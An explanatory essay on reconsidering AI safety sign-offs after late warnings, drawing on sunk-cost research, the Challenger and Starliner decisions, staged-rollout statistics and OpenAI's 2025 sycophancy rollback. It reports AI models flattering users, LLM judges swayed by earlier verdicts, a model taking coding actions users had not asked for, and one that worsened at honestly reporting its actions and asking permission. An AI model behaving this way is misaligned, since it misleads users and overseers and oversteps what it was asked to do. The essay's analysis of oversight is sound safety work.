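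On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. The exception was a set of software repairs, in which the agent's work often came with tests it had passed. Brown and colleagues suggest this made the work hard to reject. A safety sign-off also comes with passed tests, so a note that experts have approved the model could be unusually persuasive there, although Brown and colleagues did not test this.

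Asking a model to write down the opposing evidence does not solve the problem either. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Where the evidence truly conflicted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 27 claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same on 23 of 33. Human reviewers, too, benefit from recording counter-evidence only if it affects their decision.

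None of these experiments involved a model reconsidering its own safety approval. But they suggest that a company should not treat an AI reviewer's opinion as independent if the reviewer's instructions include the first reviewer's opinion.

### New managers and new auditors

Banks provide some of the best evidence on people who have to admit that an approval was wrong. A bank that comes to doubt a business loan will be repaid must set aside funds for the loss and eventually write the loan off. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. After senior executives left, their banks set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off.

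The departing executives may have been protecting loans they had approved. But a new executive also has a motive to write off her predecessor's loans at once, because he takes the blame and her later results look better. The study therefore supports the claim that newcomers retract more readily, but it doesn't show that they judge more accurately. A new safety reviewer could likewise gain a reputation for rigour by condemning a model that someone else approved.

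Audit research can check whether new reviewers find actual errors. American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered and announced more errors in their past accounts after a new partner took over, but the rate of new errors did not change. This is what one would expect if the new partners were noticing mistakes that their predecessors had missed or defended.

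Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied a larger group of listed companies over a longer period and found little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look improves audits. They also found no decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, so there may have been little for a fresh look to correct. A new partner still works for the same firm and wants to keep the same client. A colleague brought in to judge a late report at an AI company is in much the same position.

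### When standing by a sign-off is right

Many of the people who kept going in these experiments had some reason to. Finishing a project that is 90% complete costs only a tenth as much as doing the whole project, and is sensible if the result is worth that much. Arkes and Blumer discuss a similar argument about someone who has waited a long time for a bus. They can't get that time back, but each further minute may bring the bus closer, so it can be rational to keep waiting. Similarly, months of trouble-free use of a released model are evidence about its safety as well as time already spent.

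Strong original evidence can also justify confirming a sign-off after an alarming report. If extensive testing had put the chance of a serious problem at 0.1% instead of 2%, the same report with a ratio of 10 would raise it only to about 1%. That is below the 5% threshold, so a reviewer who launches has followed the evidence. Someone who saw only the alarm and the launch could still accuse her of escalation of commitment.

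People can also abandon things too early. In the experiment by Negrini and colleagues, investors became less willing to continue as their earlier stake grew. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in experiments with innovation managers that how far managers escalated their commitment to a project depended on whether their past mistake was persisting with a failing project or dropping a promising one. A reviewer who has recently caused an expensive false alarm may treat the next report differently than she would have before.

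Reversals also damage trust. Customers who lose a model without warning may stop building on the company's products, and people may start to ignore retractions if they are frequent. The company should weigh these harms when deciding whether to pause, but they are not evidence about whether the model is safe and should not affect the estimate of its danger. If a reviewer lowers her estimate because a retraction would be embarrassing, her colleagues can no longer see how much weight she gave the embarrassment.

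Bias is hard to prove from a single decision. The most direct check is to give the same evidence, without the earlier verdict, to several people who did not sign off on the model. If they consistently see more danger than the original reviewers did, the difference needs explaining. The original reviewers may have a good reason, since they know things that are not in the file, but they should be able to say what those things are.

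A company can also check whether its reviewers scrutinize welcome news as closely as unwelcome news. If they demand three reproductions of a jailbreak before they believe it, they should be equally demanding about a test that appears to clear the model. Over time, the company can also compare reviewers' estimates with outcomes. If reviewers give 50 late findings a 10% chance each of being serious, about five should turn out to be serious. If 15 do, the reviewers are dismissing findings too readily. Few companies reopen enough sign-offs to make this comparison, but they could make it with the minor findings that testers report every week.

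### Which remedies work

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five decision aids on senior executives. The executives strongly tended to keep failing new products on the market, and neither better information nor choosing their own stopping rule at launch did much to change this. The most effective aids were having the executives commit in advance to an external stopping rule and having a new person decide whether to continue or stop.

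Reviewers at AI companies who record their own threshold in the sign-off may still find reasons why it doesn't apply. The evidence is better for thresholds set by someone else, such as a board or a regulator.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project is losing. Commitment fell when decision-makers had minimum targets and missing them would lead to a change of policy. It also fell when failure was less threatening to them, and when they expected others to judge their decision process rather than the outcome. A company can apply this last finding by praising a reviewer who carefully retracts a sign-off, even if the model later proves to have been safe.

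Bringing in a new decision-maker is the remedy with the broadest evidence, which includes the studies of executives and banks and one of the two audit studies. However, the work on earlier beliefs qualifies this remedy more than any other. A newcomer who reads the old team's conclusions before the new finding may adopt their confidence, even though she isn't responsible for their decision. She should assess the finding before reading the sign-off. The experiments on language models support the same order for AI reviewers, and hiding a verdict from a model is easy. Brown and colleagues also tried lightweight countermeasures that left the verdict visible. These reduced harmful reversals but didn't eliminate them, and they also discarded corrections that had made the judge more accurate.

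There is little evidence that teaching people about the sunk cost bias reduces it. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 students in an economics class whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that term. These students did no better than psychology students who had never studied economics.

Student experiments are a poor guide to how often safety reviewers go wrong. The students mostly made one decision about imaginary money, alone, with no expertise and nobody to answer to. A safety reviewer works in a team on a technical question, and her mistakes would mostly harm strangers. Some of these differences should make her more careful, and others, such as her experience and her loyalty to the team, could make her more committed to her original decision. The studies of executives, banks, auditors and drug reviewers are closer to her situation, but they mostly concern money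 or a first approval. They justify having someone else read the late report, which does little harm if the original reviewers turn out to be unbiased, but not assuming that a reviewer who confirms her own sign-off is wrong.

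## When a reopened review ends in launch: Challenger and Starliner

NASA has twice reopened and then confirmed a readiness decision shortly before a crewed launch, and both flights ran into serious trouble. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement near the International Space Station. Its crew survived, but NASA later decided not to bring them home in the capsule.

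### What NASA had certified

Before a shuttle launch, contractors certified their hardware in writing, and NASA managers at three successive levels reviewed the certificates. The last of these reviews for Challenger took place on 15 January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, later reconstructed what the reviewers knew.

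Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had signed its certificate on 9 January. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. NASA classed these seals as critical because their failure could destroy the shuttle. After a 1985 flight came back with a damaged backup ring, NASA placed a constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived that constraint six times in a row.

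Jesse Moore, who chaired the final review, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. None of the flight's readiness papers mentioned the seal problem, so the sign-off was based on incomplete information even before the weather turned cold.

### The evening of 27 January 1986

Crosswinds forced NASA to postpone the launch to the morning of 28 January. Forecasters then predicted an overnight low of about 22°F (−6°C) and a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Mission managers discussed what the cold would do to drains and fire-suppression equipment at the launch pad, and asked everyone to call if they saw a problem. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah saw one and told Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Florida time.

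Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers were only raising questions and decided not to pass their questions on to higher management.

On a second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly explained the danger. When a booster ignites, the first ring has a fraction of a second to move into place and seal the joint. Cold makes the rubber harder and the grease thicker, so the ring would move more slowly. Hot gas might then get past it when the second ring could no longer be relied on to seal. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and Boisjoly had seen grease between them that hot gas had turned black as coal.

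Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F was much worse, but when asked, he said he couldn't quantify his concern. Two flights were too few to tell whether temperature or chance explained the difference in damage. Comparing all previous flights by temperature, including those with undamaged seals, would have been a better test. Boisjoly and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back, and they still didn't have it.

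NASA's data had gaps too. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C), but these used a test device instead of a real booster joint, and the forecast temperature was lower.

Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who had signed the company's certificate, said he could not recommend a launch either, so Thiokol had in effect retracted its approval.

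Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch limit for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of launch, after 24 successful flights. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah.

They talked for half an hour. The managers cited tests in which rings had still sealed after technicians cut large pieces out of them. They concluded that the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first failed. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.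 Four executives made the final decision. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching.

By 11 p.m. the burden of proof had changed, though Thiokol had gained no data from cold conditions in the previous two hours. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they weren't, and couldn't.

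### Who was not told

Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing in person for a delay. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that he thought the seals were a matter for his own level of management and that it had resolved the matter.

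Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

On the morning of the Challenger launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right-hand booster. They did not report it because no launch rule covered surface temperature. An AI company's staff could similarly fail to report a warning sign if they report only what the company's written triggers cover. If a safety team resolves a serious late finding by itself, the executive who signed off on the model never gets to decide whether the approval still holds.

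### Managers against engineers

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly's testimony supports this, as he recalled that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching at any point in the evening. But Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering facts.

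The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*) that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the seals, flight by flight, and that the managers followed NASA's rules that night instead of breaking them. Boisjoly's own charts included the reasons Thiokol had kept flying with eroded seals. He had to persuade people, without the numbers they were used to seeing, that a risk they had all accepted at 53°F was unacceptable at 26°F.

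Each explanation fits part of the testimony. Gradual acceptance explains why nobody had set a temperature limit before the eve of the launch. Pressure from Marshall better explains why Thiokol's executives gave up their recommendation so quickly without new cold-weather data. The two explanations call for different remedies. Giving engineers a direct line to Moore might have stopped this launch, but they would not have used it on a mild day, and the shuttle would have flown with the same faulty joint. Someone also needed to review the six waivers together.

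### Starliner's supplementary review

NASA paid Boeing to develop the Starliner capsule as a second way to take astronauts to the space station, alongside SpaceX's Crew Dragon. On 6 May 2024, a faulty rocket valve stopped the first crewed launch two hours before lift-off. Boeing then found helium leaking from the capsule's propulsion system.

According to The Space Review's *Star-crossed liner*, engineers traced the leak to a defective seal about the size of a shirt button. Replacing it would have required extensive work, and they calculated that the capsule could fly safely even with the seal missing. They also found no evidence of problems with the other seals.

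While studying the leak, they found what NASA called a "design vulnerability". If two neighbouring clusters of thrusters failed, Starliner could not perform the engine burn to leave orbit. NASA and Boeing said this would happen in less than 1% of the possible combinations of failures, and worked out a backup method that used four small thrusters.

NASA then held a supplementary, or "delta", readiness review to assess the work done since 6 May and decide whether the problems were resolved (NASA, 2024). On 29 May, reviewers approved the plans for both problems. NASA's programme manager, Steve Stich, told reporters that Starliner could tolerate a leak 100 times worse, according to SpaceNews.

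The reviewers also considered evidence from another company. On 19 May, a parachute on a Blue Origin capsule had failed to open fully because a line cutter didn't work. Starliner used a similar cutter, so engineers checked its records and found no failures in 160 tests. AI companies could likewise check their own test records when a competitor discloses a fault in its safeguards.

Starliner launched on 5 June carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Seven of the eight helium manifolds in its service module leaked during the mission, according to SpaceQ (2026), which reproduces findings from NASA's later investigation. So the engineers had been wrong to treat the first leak as an isolated defect. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a seal material that reacted with one of the propellants.

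The emergency near the space station had different probable causes, including propellant turning to vapour and deformed Teflon parts restricting its flow through the valves. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and Starliner could no longer move forward to dock. Controllers recovered four, and the spacecraft docked on 6 June.

Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for.

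The May reviewers were therefore right that Starliner could tolerate the leak they examined, but the greater danger came from a risk NASA had already accepted. Limiting a review to what is new saves time, but the original reviewers may have accepted an old risk for reasons that no longer hold. For example, an AI company might accept weak account monitoring because its model reliably refuses harmful requests. If someone then finds a jailbreak, the company should reconsider the monitoring as well as the refusals.

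### Bringing the capsule home empty

Starliner stayed at the space station for three months while engineers test-fired its thrusters in orbit and ran tests on the ground in New Mexico. On 2 August, Boeing still said that its "confidence remains high" in bringing the crew home in the capsule. On 24 August, NASA retracted its approval for Starliner to carry the astronauts home and decided to bring it back without them (*Boeing Space failures detailed in 311 page report* gives both dates). Space Daily's *Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore launched aboard Boeing’s Starliner in June 2024* (2026) explains that NASA found the risk harder to justify than waiting for a SpaceX capsule, though it had not concluded that Starliner was bound to fail.

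The engineers had much more time in the summer than in May. The May review took place 23 days after the postponed launch, and NASA had already chosen new launch dates. The August decision came 11 weeks after docking. But the crew could have waited in May too, since they were still on the ground. Missing the early June launch dates might have meant spending about ten days replacing the rocket's batteries.

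NASA also had better evidence in August, because it could study thrusters that had failed in flight. NASA and its contractors had done the May analysis jointly. In the summer, NASA staff outside the Starliner programme felt excluded from critical decisions, while the programme's own staff felt overwhelmed by outside input. Outsiders were evidently challenging the analysis, but the review was hardly independent.

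NASA said no only in August, when refusing was more disruptive than it would have been in May. Refusing to launch in May might have delayed the flight by a few weeks, or longer if Boeing had needed to repair the capsule. Refusing to bring the crew home in Starliner turned a mission planned for eight to 14 days into a stay of 286 days, and left Boeing without proof that its capsule could return people safely. But by August, NASA had watched five thrusters fail with people on board, and it had another spacecraft that could bring them home. In May, no other vehicle could have performed Starliner's test flight. An AI company may similarly find it easier to retract a sign-off if it has an older model that can do the same work.

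### What investigators found in 2026

NASA released the investigation report on 19 February 2026 and classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category includes the shuttle disasters, but also any accident that costs at least $2 million. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he was not comparing Starliner with those disasters, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

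In a letter to staff quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman wrote that the inquiries into Starliner's earlier flights had often stopped at the immediate cause of a fault or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly". He also criticised NASA for letting its wish to have two crew vehicles influence discussions of risk. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

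The programme was also under almost constant deadline pressure. The Space Review reports that in the five years before the crewed flight, it spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate data during the mission. Some staff saw optimistic presentations by programme managers and Boeing as lobbying, and one compared disagreeing to "pushing a rock uphill". Others felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, much as Lund had felt about the shuttle's boosters.

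Many of these complaints concern the summer meetings, which included shouting and had no published agenda. NASA reached its cautious decision in August despite how it ran those meetings, so the decision is not a good reason to copy them. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* reports that investigators found crew safety was the main focus of discussion throughout, but some staff told them it was less central than it should have been.

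NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, and its Office of Inspector General blamed the delay on ambiguous reporting rules. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who should decide how the crew returned. AI companies could avoid similar confusion by specifying in advance who classifies a serious incident, how soon, and who then takes over the decision.

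As of September 2026, NASA did not plan to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Judging decisions by their outcomes

Challenger's crew died and Starliner's came home, but a decision to launch can be bad even when the crew survives. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out that five of the seals on Challenger's boosters held that morning despite the cold. If the sixth had held too, NASA would have recorded its 25th successful flight, and Boisjoly would have looked too cautious. The decision to launch would have been just as poor, because the managers would have had the same evidence.

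The empty Starliner landed safely in September 2024, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. That doesn't make NASA's August decision to keep them on the station wrong, because NASA had to decide without knowing how the thrusters would behave. During the descent, a thruster in the crew cabin section failed, leaving only one thruster, with no backup, for that direction of control. If that one had failed too, anyone on board would have died. NASASpaceflight takes this as confirmation that NASA was right. But the failure was in a different set of thrusters from those that had failed before docking, so it is stronger evidence about the capsule's overall reliability than about NASA's reasoning in August.

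The May decision was much better justified on the leak than on the thrusters. The engineers had a reasoned case that Starliner could tolerate the leak. But NASA accepted the thruster risk after seeing failures on two earlier flights that it didn't fully understand.

Hindsight also affects the evidence about both flights, because witnesses described the meetings after they knew how each flight had ended. Investigators rarely examine flights that launch after a late warning and end without incident. The two cases therefore illustrate how a reopened review can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

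## Staged rollout gates and what they can detect

An AI company that hosts its model can release it to 1% of its users, watch what happens and then decide about everyone else. NASA had no such option on the eve of a flight and could only launch or wait. Software companies have used this method for years. They call it a staged rollout, and they often call the first small release a canary test, after the birds that warned miners of gas. Each point at which the company may widen access is a gate, where it can reconsider the sign-off using evidence its reviewers did not have.

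### A gate as an algorithm

A typical gate has four steps:

1. The company gives the new version to a set share of users, picked at random, and keeps an equally large comparison group on the old version.
2. It waits for a set time, or until enough data has arrived.
3. It compares the two groups' measurements with limits it wrote down beforehand.
4. It widens access, holds it where it is, or turns the new version off.

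*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber automates these steps. In its example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20% and 50%, and to everyone on the fifth day. Software continuously compares measurements such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes. If the new version does significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and they or the system can turn the feature off.

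Zhao and colleagues offer several rules for when to widen access. The simplest widens it after a day unless an alarm has sounded. Another widens it once there is enough data to detect a decline of a chosen size, such as 2%. A third sets the pace according to the estimated risk and how much risk the company will tolerate. The time-based rule is easy to understand, but it can widen access before anyone has enough data to know whether the feature works.

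The company also has to choose what to compare. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix measures the time a film takes to start after the user presses play. The average wait can stay the same while more people wait a very long time, so Netflix compares the whole distribution, checking for every waiting time whether a larger share of users now wait longer than that. A chatbot update could similarly become a little less flattering to most people and much more flattering to a few, with no change in the average.

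Uber and Netflix widen access by number of users, starting with a random sample, so what happens to the first users is a fair guide to what will happen to the rest. AI companies also widen access by trust, starting with people they have vetted, or by capability, starting with some functions switched off. OpenAI combined trust and capability when it opened Astra to the public but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

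Starting with vetted users helps limit harm, because they are less likely to misuse a model and easier to hold to account. But because they rarely misuse it, the company learns little about the harm a wider release could cause. A company that gives a model to 50 banks, for example, will learn whether the safeguards interfere with their work, but very little about what a criminal would do with it. Holding back a function also prevents the company from learning how people will use it.

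*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that research on canary releases evaluates software on engagement or system performance, and that few researchers have formally studied how well these methods transfer to AI models.

### How many users it takes

Suppose a company gives a model to n users and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

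3 ÷ n

If a rollout stage finds no cases of a harm among n users, the company can be about 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than 3 in n users. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 at that confidence level, the company needs about 300,000 users and no cases.

A company with a million users that copied Uber's percentages would have 10,000 users in its first stage. If none were harmed, it could rule out only rates of harm above about 1 in 3,300. If there was still no harm at the 20% stage, it could rule out rates above about 1 in 67,000. It would reach 300,000 users only at the stage that gives the model to half its customers.

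These figures assume that the company learns of every case. If people report only one case in 50, the rate of reports is 1 in 5 million users, and the company needs about 15 million users to rule out that rate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 as 500 million people a week, so 15 million was 3% of its users, but most companies don't have that many.

Automated monitoring can greatly reduce the number of users needed to detect the harm. In a deliberately difficult test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber examples. If it did as well on real cases, 372,000 users would be enough. But when the harm is this rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Among 300,000 users with about three real cases, a monitor that wrongly flags one user in 1,000 would flag about 300 innocent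 people, and someone would have to examine every flag.

The rule of three also helps estimate how many people will be harmed before a staged rollout is likely to detect the problem. If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000, it will affect about three of the 300,000 users on average. If only one case in 50 leads to a report, about 150 people will be harmed before the company has a 95% chance of receiving one. That may be tolerable for a fault that deletes a file, but not for a harm that must not happen even once.

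Harms that also happen without the model are harder to measure, because a single case doesn't show that the model caused it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, in a sample of conversations from after August 2025. Some of those people would have been ill anyway. If an update doubled the share to 0.14%, the company would need about 34,000 users with the update and 34,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the update raised the share only to 0.08%, it would need about 1.2 million users in each group. Among 500 million users, that smaller increase would still mean 50,000 more people showing possible signs.

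OpenAI can now get some of this evidence without exposing anyone to the new model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. An automated grader then looked for answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The company forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, an increase it judged acceptable.

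When OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's actual record, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. So the method works reasonably well for problems that occur a few times in 10,000 answers. Because it replaces only the last answer, it cannot show how a conversation would have developed with the new model from the start.

### Looking more than once

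A company that waits for 300,000 users before it looks at the data may let a bad model run for days longer than necessary, but looking every hour will raise more false alarms. If an ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once, repeating it at 20 evenly spaced points as the data accumulates raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 25%. That is lower than the 64% for 20 independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data. Lindon and colleagues found that developers at Netflix tested repeatedly with a tool meant for a single test because they wanted to catch faults early.

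The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids the problem. The company keeps a running total of the evidence and ends the test when the total crosses one of two limits.

Suppose the company would accept a model that harms 1 user in 100,000 but not one that harms 3 in 100,000, and wants at most about a 5% chance of either mistake. The running total is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here comparing the higher rate with the lower one:

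total = 1.10 × (harmed users) − 0.00002 × (all users)

Each harmed user adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the running total, because a case is three times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Every user also subtracts the difference between the two rates, so 10,000 users without a case lower the total by 0.2. The company stops the release if the total reaches +2.94 and clears the model if it reaches −2.94. These limits follow from the 5% error rates, because ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

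The company can check this total after every user without raising more false alarms. For an acceptable model, the expected value of the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is therefore at most 1 in 19, or about 5%.

| Harmed users so far | Stop the release if they appear within the first | Clear the model if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
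| 0 | – | 147,000 users |
| 1 | – | 202,000 users |
| 2 | – | 257,000 users |
| 3 | 17,500 users | 312,000 users |
| 4 | 72,500 users | 367,000 users |
| 5 | 127,400 users | 422,000 users |

If a model is at the acceptable rate, the total falls by an average of about 0.000009 per user (0.00001 × 1.10 − 0.00002). It ends at −2.94 in 95% of tests and at +2.94 in the other 5%, which averages −2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.000009 gives an average test length of about 294,000 users.

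With an unsafe model, the total rises by about 0.000013 per user, so the company stops the release after about 204,000 users on average, by which point the model has harmed about six people. The real average is slightly higher, because each case adds 1.10 at once and usually takes the total past the limit. If the company could run only one test, it would need about 524,000 users to get the same error rates.

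A model with a true rate between the two, such as 2 in 100,000, takes longer to test on average, and the test could decide either way. Lindon and colleagues limit the length of tests by adding a rule that ends the test once any remaining difference must be too small to matter. The rule also lets developers know in advance the maximum number of users the test will need.

Uber uses a version of Wald's test that averages over many possible effect sizes, so engineers don't have to choose a single unacceptable rate. When Zhao and colleagues tested a week of data every hour and treated repeat visits by the same person as independent, false alarms exceeded the intended 5%. They brought the rate back below 5% by accounting for the repeat visits. An AI company that counts conversations needs the same correction, because 300 conversations may all come from one person.

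### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rollout gate that measures the wrong thing fails even if its statistics are perfect. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

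Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these versions in an A/B test with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH's results on OpenAI's fixed question sets also generally looked good.

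According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate the user, with over-the-top language, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before the launch.

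OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it launched the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers had a concern they could not quantify, as Roger Boisjoly did on the eve of the Challenger launch.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish an A/B test, which measures whether a feature is successful, from a staged rollout, which checks whether it is causing a regression. OpenAI's test did the former, measuring whether people liked the update and kept using it. Flattery tends to increase both, so the fault itself improved the scores. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update.

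The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

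OpenAI rolled back the update quickly once the public complained, but the version it restored, a March update called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. If the new and old versions share a fault, comparing them cannot reveal it and a rollback cannot remove it.

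### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

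There is some evidence that OpenAI kept the last promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card for a routine ChatGPT update on 6 August. It distinguishes the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the July version, which some other OpenAI products were still using under the same name. One card doesn't show that every small update gets one, but it is a clear improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update.

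OpenAI has also expanded its testing. In May 2025, the company was still researching emotional reliance separately from its launch process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports on simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated user responds to what the model says. These conversations can reveal problems that build up over many answers and that tests of single answers would miss.

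OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour has a mixed record. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to take actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, because such behaviour was still rare. Two months later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become worse at honestly reporting what it had done and at asking for permission. OpenAI had promised to treat this sort of behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but the decision also came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so the promise may not have been the main reason.

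The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the newer, safer version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company needs to know how many people use its product, but using that number as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake of April 2025.

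### GPT-5.6 and restricted first releases

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners at the request of two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to TechSpot (2026), the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals had access to the model.

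The preview began on 26 June. According to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but its executives could not explain how officials judged the customers. The executives also said that the voluntary testing process promised in a recent executive order did not exist yet.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such government access a lasting default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The post said the company hoped to learn from the preview whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. It also said that general release would follow in the coming weeks, so, as with Astra, OpenAI had announced the likely outcome before it had the results.

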